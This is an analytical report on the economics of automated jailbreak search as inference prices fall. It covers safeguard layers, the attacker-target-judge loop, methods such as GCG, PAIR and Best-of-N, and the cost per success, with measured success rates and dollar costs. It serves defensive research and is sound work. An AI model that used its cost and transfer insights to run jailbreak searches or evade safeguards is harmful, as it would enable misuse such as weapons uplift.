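# Falling inference prices and the economics of automated jailbreak search

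## Jailbreaks, safeguards and automated search

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its safeguards should block, such as one for help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand, and many still do. Since 2023, software has also been able to search for them reliably. It sends a model one attempt after another, sometimes thousands, and keeps the ones that work.

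Each jailbreak attempt uses inference (running a trained model), which costs money. Inference has become much cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed budget can afford more attempts than a few years ago. How much that helps depends on what an attempt consists of, who charges for it, and what other obstacles the attacker must overcome to get a usable answer.

### Tokens and paid access

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average a little less than an English word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models on their own servers and sell access by the token, usually charging more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Each request is called a query, and the customer sees the reply but not the systems that produced it.

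Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models without an account or supervision. Users pay for their own hardware and electricity, or rent hardware from someone else.

The computation needed to run a language model grows with the model's size and the length of the text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures jailbreak attacks by the computation they use. It relies on a standard approximation that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs roughly 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. Halving the number of parameters halves the computation, so it matters a great deal whether a small model can do the attacker's work.

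### The layers of a safeguard

The innermost layer of protection is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Some models have no other protection, and refusal training can be weak on its own. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one of Anthropic's models against jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons that they had held back from training. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts. With a second layer around it, the system refused more than 95%.

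That second layer consists of classifiers, separate models that flag harmful text. An input classifier checks the customer's message. An output classifier updates its score for the model's reply at every token and cuts the reply off if the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, because every slice has holes but an attack has to find a path through all the slices at once.

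Classifiers cost money too, and the defender pays to run them on all traffic, though the overwhelming majority of customers want nothing harmful. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's chatbot refused by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that cuts both figures. A very cheap first screen uses the model's internal signals as it runs, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The system also judges each reply together with the message that prompted it, because attackers had learned to obtain replies that looked innocent on their own. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues still write that no defence is perfectly robust.

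The outermost layer of safeguards applies to the customer's account. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the tools: logging and monitoring what users do, banning those who appear malicious, verifying identities, and capping the number of queries a user may send. A classifier assesses one conversation, but a provider monitoring an account can count failed attempts across many conversations. An automated search produces many failures, so this layer can hinder it but hardly affects someone who already has a working jailbreak.

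Only a hosted model can have all three layers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, and there is no account to ban. NIST adds that an attacker who controls the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Such an attacker has little need to search for a jailbreak, so the economics of search matter most for hosted models.

### One-off and universal jailbreaks

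Some jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity, so an attacker can reuse it by swapping in a new question. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls it "a reusable key".

Sharma and colleagues focused their defence on universal jailbreaks because of how they expect a novice to cause mass harm. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the novice has many questions. The answers have to be detailed and dependable, since a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in twenty is therefore of little use. Universal jailbreaks also make economic sense for an attacker, who pays for the search once and can spread the cost over every later question or sell the result.

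Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, require success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues asked paid testers to get a model to answer all ten questions in a set, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A looser definition makes a model look cheaper to break, so a dollar cost is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

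### The search loop

Automated search repeats a short cycle: propose an attempt, query the target, judge the reply, and go round again. Three models usually take part.

The attacker model writes the attempts. It can be an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine or a rented hosted one, and the attacker pays either way. The target model is the model under attack, with any filters its provider has placed around it. The provider runs it and bills the account that sent the query, so someone else pays for this part if the account is stolen or runs on free credit. The judge, a third model or sometimes a simple rule, decides whether the reply amounts to compliance, also at the attacker's expense. After a failure, the software starts another round, often feeding the reply and the verdict back to the attacker model. NIST notes that the procedure needs only the ability to send queries, and no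 person has to refine the attempts.

The cost of an automated search includes running the judge, which is easy to overlook. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge read about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per attempt. A judge as large as the target would therefore use most of the computation. However, the targets in those experiments were small open-weight models. When the target is an expensive hosted model, its tokens probably account for most of the cost, because a small judge costs much less per token.

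Judges also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 attempts. The judges wrongly reported success on 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. An attacker whose judge misses a success discards a working jailbreak and keeps paying for more attempts. A false report of success wastes less computation but may end the search with a useless answer. Timm and colleagues scored replies for compliance, relevance and harmful detail but did not check their scientific accuracy, so their price for a jailbreak doesn't measure the price of getting correct instructions.

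### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed input or series of inputs that does not change in response to the target's replies. An adaptive attack uses those replies to choose what to try next. Timm and colleagues point out that the distinction depends on feedback, so a model that rewrites a request once without seeing how the target responds is still producing a static attack.

Static attacks are cheap to run, but they become less effective over time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. An attacker may therefore have to pay for a search more than once.

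Tests that use only static attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller test, where two adaptive jailbreak methods defeated both fixed defences.

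*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is about prompt injection, a related attack in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. On one small model, the best static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 that the researchers had picked out as vulnerable, so some of the gap may be due to the choice of cases.

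Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker who has the weights (white-box access) can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Some services reveal only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished reply and has to learn by trial and error. Most customers of a hosted model have this lowest level of access, where paying per query limits attackers most. Some jailbreaks are transferable, so an attacker can get around this limit by developing one on a downloaded model and then trying it on a hosted one.

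### From hand-written prompts to software

People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had little success. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first reliable automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG needs the weights of the model it runs on, but the attacks it produced transferred to closed models, with success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

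Three months later, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) published PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR used an attacker model instead of a human to write the jailbreaks, and needed only the target's replies. They allowed GCG about 256,000 queries per harmful request, whereas PAIR's successes against Vicuna, an open-weight model, took ten queries on average and cost less than three cents each. That average excludes the requests on which PAIR failed. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

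In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described automated attacks as slow and expensive, and found that expert humans routinely did better. To the extent that this remains true, part of an attacker's cost is skilled labour, which does not get cheaper when inference does.

### Work factor

In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort an adversary must spend to break it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the concept in 1975 in their list of design principles for secure systems. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* summarises it as the idea that stronger measures mean more work for the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder took the concept from physical security and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. Drilling into a safe takes a certain number of minutes, but an attacker may be able to break a program with an overlooked flaw immediately.

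Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by comparing two models. One complies with a harmful request at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%, although breaking the second took ten times the effort. The usual test shows whether an attacker can break a model, but predicting misuse also requires knowing whether the attack is worth its cost. On this view, a defender only needs to make attacks too expensive for the people likely to attempt them.

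As a simple model, suppose each attempt costs c, including all three models and a share of the cost of the accounts, and has the same independent chance p of working. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a jailbreak is c/p. At one cent per attempt and one success in 10,000, that is $100. Real adaptive searches use the results of earlier attempts, so p changes during the search, but the formula still shows what affects the cost. Cheaper inference lowers c, and may also raise p if the same money now buys a more capable attacker model. Refusal training and classifiers lower p, and bans raise c. If p is zero for everything the attacker's tools can produce, the attack fails however cheap inference becomes.

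Nasr and colleagues are wary of treating an attack's high cost as protection. They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence works, not how long it holds out. In their view, a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of rented processors is not secure in the way a good cipher is. The difference matters when computing prices fall. Each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the work of guessing it, so ten more bits cancel a thousandfold drop in the price of computing. No one has found a comparable way to strengthen a language model's safeguards, and some attacks are already cheap. FAR.AI reported in July 2026 that two leading models could be broken for under $300 each.

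## How fast inference prices are falling

In the formula c/p, cheaper inference mainly lowers c, the cost of an attempt. Published estimates of how fast inference prices are falling range from almost no change to a 900-fold drop per year, largely because researchers use "price" to mean two different things.

The list price is what a provider charges per million tokens for a given product. The quality-adjusted price is the lowest price at which anyone sells a fixed level of performance, whichever model delivers it. A company can charge the same for its best model year after year while the price of matching its first version falls sharply, because smaller, newer models catch up. Both prices matter to an attacker, who needs one particular model as the target of a search but can use any competent model for the other jobs.

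### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how fast the price of a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat). It used the scores of well-known models as thresholds and looked for the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as high. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

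In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions at a price of $0.12, over 300 times cheaper.

Epoch AI compared prices per token, which leaves out the fact that newer models often write much more text to reach an answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by working out the whole cost of running a benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest price any host charged for it, with data from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted an equation of the form

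ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and the logit, ln(Y/(1−Y)), stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. Holding the score fixed, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

That factor was roughly 5 to 10 for models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. With all models included, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. The coding result rests on only 21 price points, and its margin of error is wide enough to allow for no fall at all.

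Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data begin after the market's first and perhaps steepest price cuts, and they had far more models per benchmark. Their estimate is the better guide to the cost of a search, since an attacker pays for every token a model writes.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from price competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They took the price trend for open-weight models, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home gets this part of the saving whatever the big providers charge.

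The rate also depends heavily on how good the model has to be. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold a year for those with the lowest. Weak models were already cheap, and the large price drops were for abilities that had recently been expensive.

### List prices by tier

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks list prices instead. Du sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers by the price of a million input tokens: economy models below $0.50, mid-tier models from $0.50 to $5, and flagships above $5. For each tier, Du fitted an exponential decline and reported its half-life, the time it takes the price to halve. A half-life of h years means prices fall by a factor of 2^(1/h) each year.

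| Tier | Half-life (years) | Yearly fall | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 | 1.9-fold | 19% |
| Mid-tier | 1.55 | 1.6-fold | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 | 1.2-fold | 3% |

The curve fitted to flagship prices explains so little of their variation that they show no real trend. The other two fits are also weak, so 1.9 and 1.6 are rough figures.

These slow declines are compatible with the fast ones above. Customers who needed only GPT-4's level of performance could get it for 300 times less by switching to Phi 4, although the price of GPT-4 itself did not fall that much. By Du's thresholds, GPT-4 is a flagship model and Phi 4 an economy model, so neither tier's curve includes the saving from switching.

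Defining the tiers by price also hides some of the fall, because a flagship model that drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier instead of lowering its average. Du doesn't apply the thresholds consistently either, since the example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30. These problems make the exact half-lives less reliable than the general pattern.

Du also reports that the cost of inference at equivalent quality fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is a five- to sixfold fall per year, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found by another method.

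### What tokens cost in late 2026

The two most expensive mainstream models now cost the same. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's top models, at half those prices.

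Models at the low end are about 80 times cheaper. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI has charged the same for GPT-6 Luna. Hosted open-weight models cost about as much. LM Market Cap lists Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B at $0.12 and $0.37, though the site collects its prices from elsewhere and is a weaker source than a provider's own page. Du found some models from the company Liquid at $0.01 per million input tokens in March 2026.

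| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | Google Cloud |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | OpenAI |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted open-weight | $0.12 | – | $0.37 | LM Market Cap |

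Whether flagship prices have risen depends on the starting point. Du traces the fall in input prices for OpenAI's main models from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and OpenAI still lists GPT-5.3 at $1.75. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 in September 2026, and its successor costs $8. Both prices are a steep rise from GPT-5.3, but OpenAI has also sold specialised reasoning models for much more, including o1-pro at $150.

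Anthropic's prices have followed a similar path. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 for input and $75 for output, and the current Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Anthropic now also sells a more expensive line above Opus, called Fable. The latest Fable model costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50. The best model on sale therefore costs less than GPT-4 or Opus 4.1 did, but more than some of the flagships in between.

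### Reasoning and caching

List prices are also an incomplete guide to the cost of a reply, because many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Google Cloud bills that reasoning at the same rate as the answer. Suppose a customer sends Gemini 4 Carbon 1,000 tokens and gets a 500-token answer. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the query costs 1.4 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the query costs 11.4 cents, about eight times as much.

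People who always want the best model have not seen their costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the period they studied, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

Reasoning models have usually cost more per token too. Du puts the average premium at 31.5 times the price of other models, but that average covers only four quarters, and in one of them the premium was 83 times. In another quarter, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a reasoning model at $0.55, about half the price of non-reasoning models at the time. Du takes this as evidence that the premium came more from market power than from the cost of reasoning.

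Developers are trying to reduce token counts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes the same claim for the newer models. Other changes can increase token counts. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) in Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, so sending the same document could cost up to 35% more at the same price per token.

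When a customer sends the same opening text repeatedly, the provider can cache its processed form and charge less for reusing it. On Fable 5.2, a 10,000-token opening costs 8 cents to process without caching, 10 cents to process and store for five minutes, and 0.2 cents to reuse. Sending it 100 times within those five minutes costs about 30 cents with caching, instead of $8.

Automated searches send much of the same input repeatedly, so caching can reduce their cost. The judge's grading instructions are the same at every attempt, and each new message in a long conversation with the target is sent with the earlier ones. The price of cached input has also been falling faster than that of ordinary input. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the ordinary input price by 20% and the cached price by 60%. But caching doesn't reduce the cost of output. In the example above, 100 replies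 of 500 tokens each would add $2, far more than the cached input, and reasoning would add more.

Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait in a queue. An adaptive attack can make less use of this discount than a static one, because it would have to wait in the queue at every step.

### Which price a search follows

Any sufficiently capable model can serve as the attacker model or the judge, so the cost of both follows the quality-adjusted price. An attacker can expect to find an equally capable attacker model next year for a fifth or a tenth of this year's price. But someone who wants to break Fable 5.2 has to query Fable 5.2 itself and pay what Anthropic charges. The cost of those queries follows the flagship list price, which has no steady downward trend.

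Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attempt costs one cent, half for the attacker model and judge and half for the target. If the first half gets five times cheaper each year and the second only 1.2 times cheaper, then after two years the attacker model and judge together cost 0.02 cents and the target costs about 0.35 cents. The attempt has become less than three times cheaper, but it would have become 25 times cheaper if both halves had fallen at the faster rate. The real split varies from attack to attack, but the part that falls more slowly soon makes up most of the cost.

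Attackers can get around the slow fall in target prices in two ways. If a jailbreak developed on a downloaded model transfers to the target, the attacker needs fewer target queries. An attacker who needs only the help a flagship could give two years ago can also attack a cheap model that has since reached that level, and then the target's price falls quickly too. The slow fall in prices therefore mainly protects the newest abilities, which developers worry about most.

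The fast rate applies only while the skill required of the attacker model stays the same. If safeguards improve so that only a stronger model can get past them, the attacker has to keep upgrading and loses part of the saving.

### Why the fall might slow

Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest price drops in its data were recent and might not last, and its price table stops in February 2025. Du's results give some support to that caution, since an index of how much quality a dollar buys rose more than fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year.

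Gundlach and colleagues, whose data run through most of 2025, still found that prices fell rapidly. They excluded price rises that occurred when a cheap host stopped offering an old model, and this exclusion favours their finding. It probably matters little to an attacker, because a newer model is usually available at a similar price.

Competition is a less dependable source of savings than technology, because once companies have given up their profit margins, prices can fall only as fast as costs do. Du dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. Gundlach and colleagues also found a sudden price drop among mid-scoring closed models but not among open-weight ones, and they suspect that competition caused it.

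Some providers may now be trying to restore their profit margins. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the trade news site Forkast argued that the leading companies were holding their standard prices steady to protect their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic then cut their top prices by a fifth in November, which weakens the argument a little. But Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended, and will double the prices of several of the cheaper Gemini Flash models on 1 January 2027.

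The lowest prices show no sign of levelling off yet. An older Anthropic price list has Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 for input and $5 for output, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5. Even if competition and hardware lowered prices no further, a 3-fold improvement in algorithms each year would make an attacker model of fixed skill 27 times cheaper to run in three years.

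## What an automated search costs and what more spending buys

A cheaper attacker model saves more when that model makes up a larger share of the cost of an attempt. The value of the saving depends on how many extra jailbreaks the money buys, and for most attacks each additional dollar buys fewer.

### The cost equation

For a search that makes n attempts,

total cost = F + n × (attacker tokens × price + target tokens × price + judge tokens × price)

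F is the one-time cost of developing the attack. The bracketed term is the cost of one attempt, c in the formula c/p, minus that attempt's share of the cost of accounts.

The cost of a success is the average spending per harmful request divided by the success rate. If a search spends an average of $2 per request and succeeds on 40% of them, each success costs $5, because the attacker has also paid for the failures. Published figures, such as PAIR's three cents, often exclude spending on failed requests.

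Dividing the spending per request by the success rate also shows how much a defence raises an attacker's cost per success. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. The average success rate across seven attack methods fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, so an attacker who spends as much on each request as before pays about five times as much per success.

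A cheaper attacker model can save very little. If an attacker call costs $0.00010 and a target call costs $0.00358, an attempt costs $0.00368, excluding the judge, and the attacker model accounts for 2.7% of that. Cutting the attacker model's price by 90% saves about 2.4%, while the same cut in the target's price would save 88%. The attacker model's share can be even smaller at late-2026 prices, since flagship tokens cost 80 times as much as those of the cheapest mainstream models. If one of those cheap models attacked a flagship and both handled the same number of tokens, the attacker model's share would be about 1.2%.

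Judging can make up most of a search's cost when the target is cheap and the judge is expensive. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used GPT-4o to judge every reply. When the target was a small model such as GPT-4o-mini, the judge made up 95% of the cost, so a 90% cut in the judge's price would have reduced the total cost by about 86%.

The fixed cost F used to consist mainly of skilled labour, but AI agents can now do some of that work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a paper about an attack and writes working code for it. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and the overshoots and undershoots nearly cancelled out. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks,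 and reproducing an attack is easier than inventing one. An attacker still has to pay for research if the provider has blocked the published methods and a new one is needed.

### Measuring cost in operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks by counting arithmetic operations, because prices change and vary between providers. The simplest attack picks one of eight templates at random for each attempt, so it requires computation only for the target's reply and the judge's verdict. PAIR also runs an attacker model, which had 7 billion parameters in these experiments. GCG, the gradient attack, requires far more computation per step because it tests 128 candidate changes to the input and calculates a gradient, which the researchers counted as three more passes through the model.

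One GCG step on a target with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens of input takes about 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or 183 trillion, by the 2NL rule. The same model takes 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply. A test that counts each as one attempt obscures a roughly fiftyfold difference in computation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the attacks up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They then plotted the share of requests on which the attack succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request, which they called a risk-compute curve. Their main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, the average number of operations per request at which the curve first reaches half of the requests.

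| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
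| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

*Trillions of operations per request to reach 50% risk, from Ehghaghi and colleagues. "Not reached" means the attack broke fewer than half of the requests in ten attempts.*

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the cost rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates and 2.5-fold for PAIR. An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the larger model's advantage was closer to threefold. Templates still jailbroke the largest model on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

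More training did not always make a model more expensive to break. Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of fine-tuning, and the two later stages halved the cost of the template attack. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B somewhat more expensive to break with templates or PAIR but much easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces strings that look nothing like ordinary text.

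The compute needed for a jailbreak also varied by subject. On the version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, reaching 50% risk took about five times as many operations for harassment as for cybercrime. An average over all subjects can therefore overstate the compute needed for the subject an attacker cares about.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could save money by developing a jailbreak on a small model and using it on a larger one. They ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3 8B, where they worked on 15% of requests. Nearly all of that success came in the first few steps, so running GCG longer on the small model was cheap but added almost nothing against the larger one.

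The totals seem to count only part of the judge's work. By the 2NL rule, an 8-billion-parameter judge reading 2,000 tokens performs 32 trillion operations per verdict, more than several of the totals in the table. Counting the judge in full would raise every figure and narrow the gaps between small and large targets. The study is also narrower than its title might suggest, with no flagship models, no classifiers and no attacks adapted to a particular defence.

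If a rented graphics processor costs $1 an hour and performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, the 399.7 trillion operations that GCG needed on the 7-billion-parameter model would take four seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent.

The running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report imply a higher cost. A GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one processor, or 54 to 180 seconds per request, which costs 1.5 to 5 cents at the same assumed rent. The cost is higher because these runs continued past the 50% mark, for up to ten steps, and because real hardware seldom reaches the speed assumed above. GCG broke 73% of requests on the largest Qwen2.5 model, so each success cost at most about 7 cents in computing, which would deter hardly anyone.

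### Why returns diminish

Ten attempts show only the start of how the success rate rises with more attempts. An attacker with more money can keep going, and how much the extra attempts help depends on how the chance of success varies from one request to another.

Take a single request first, with a fixed, independent chance p of success per attempt, as in the formula c/p. One attempt fails with probability 1−p, so all N fail with probability (1−p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

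1 − (1−p)^N

If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. The chance that every attempt has failed halves every 69 attempts. As long as attempts are independent and each has the same nonzero chance of success, a long enough search will almost certainly succeed.

In many experiments on a whole set of requests, the share still unbroken after N attempts falls as a power law, N^(−b), which is much slower than the exponential decline for a single request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both patterns can be true at once. The chance that a given request remains unbroken falls exponentially, but the rate depends on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and p is extremely low for some requests. After N attempts,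 the search has broken most requests with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many requests have a very small p. Suppose that near zero the density of requests is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1−p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the unbroken share is approximately

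∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the connection also holds in reverse under mild conditions: if the curve follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−0.3), or almost exactly one half. A hundred times as many cut it to about a quarter of its original value. Cutting the unbroken share from 50% to 5% takes more than 2,000 times as many attempts. So if attempts become ten times cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can halve the number of requests that remain unbroken.

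When b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over all requests, and with it the average cost, is infinite, because a few nearly hopeless requests would absorb unlimited spending. A sensible attacker therefore gives up on a request after a set number of attempts. Suppose the unbroken share is exactly N^(−0.3). With a limit of 1,000 attempts per request, the search breaks 87% of requests and uses about 206 attempts per success. With a limit of 10,000, it breaks 94% and uses about 960 per success. The additional successes take about 11,500 attempts each.

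Diminishing returns matter little to someone who has many possible questions and will accept answers to only the easy ones. A novice who needs every step of a long procedure and has no universal jailbreak is affected much more, because the hardest step may cost more than all the others combined.

### When the curve flattens

The power law assumes that every request would eventually succeed. If a share f of the requests has p = 0, the success rate cannot exceed 1−f. It rises with spending and then levels off, after which more spending does not raise it.

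It is difficult to tell requests that an attack can never succeed on from very hard ones. If 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that, in experiments on small open-weight models, the attack never succeeded on up to 43 of 400 requests when a strict judge scored the replies. Some of these may be impossible for the attack, and others may only need more attempts.

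A curve can also flatten because the attack method has reached its limit. If the target always gives the same reply to the same input, a set of eight fixed templates cannot benefit from more than eight attempts. The GCG strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred between models levelled off at 15% for a similar reason, since more work on the small model did not produce strings that worked better on the large one. In both cases a different attack might still succeed, so the plateau does not prove that the target is safe.

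An automated judge's mistakes can also create a false plateau. Hughes and colleagues stopped searching on a request once their judge reported a jailbreak, then checked the reported successes by hand. If the judge was wrong, they counted the request as unbroken, even though the search had stopped early. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off.

### What Best-of-N sampling found

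Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N, a very simple search method that sends the same request repeatedly, with small random alterations, until the judge classifies a reply as a success. It doesn't use earlier replies to choose later alterations, so its results show what repetition alone can achieve.

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. The search succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, had succeeded on 0.6% with Claude and none with Gemini. All these models date from 2024, before Anthropic published its classifier system. The researchers had also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter.

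To describe the curves, they fitted the equation

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

When the success rate is high, its negative logarithm is close to the unbroken share, so this is nearly the power law above. The slope *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied widely. The reported success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply values of *b* from about 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini.

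Their figures for GPT-4o show how quickly the price of another success rises.

| Attempts per request | Total cost | Requests broken | Average cost per broken request | Cost of each additional one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8.66 | 49.4% | $0.11 | – |
| 1,000 | $86.60 | 74.4% | $0.73 | $2 |
| 10,000 | $866.00 | 88.7% | $6.14 | $34 |

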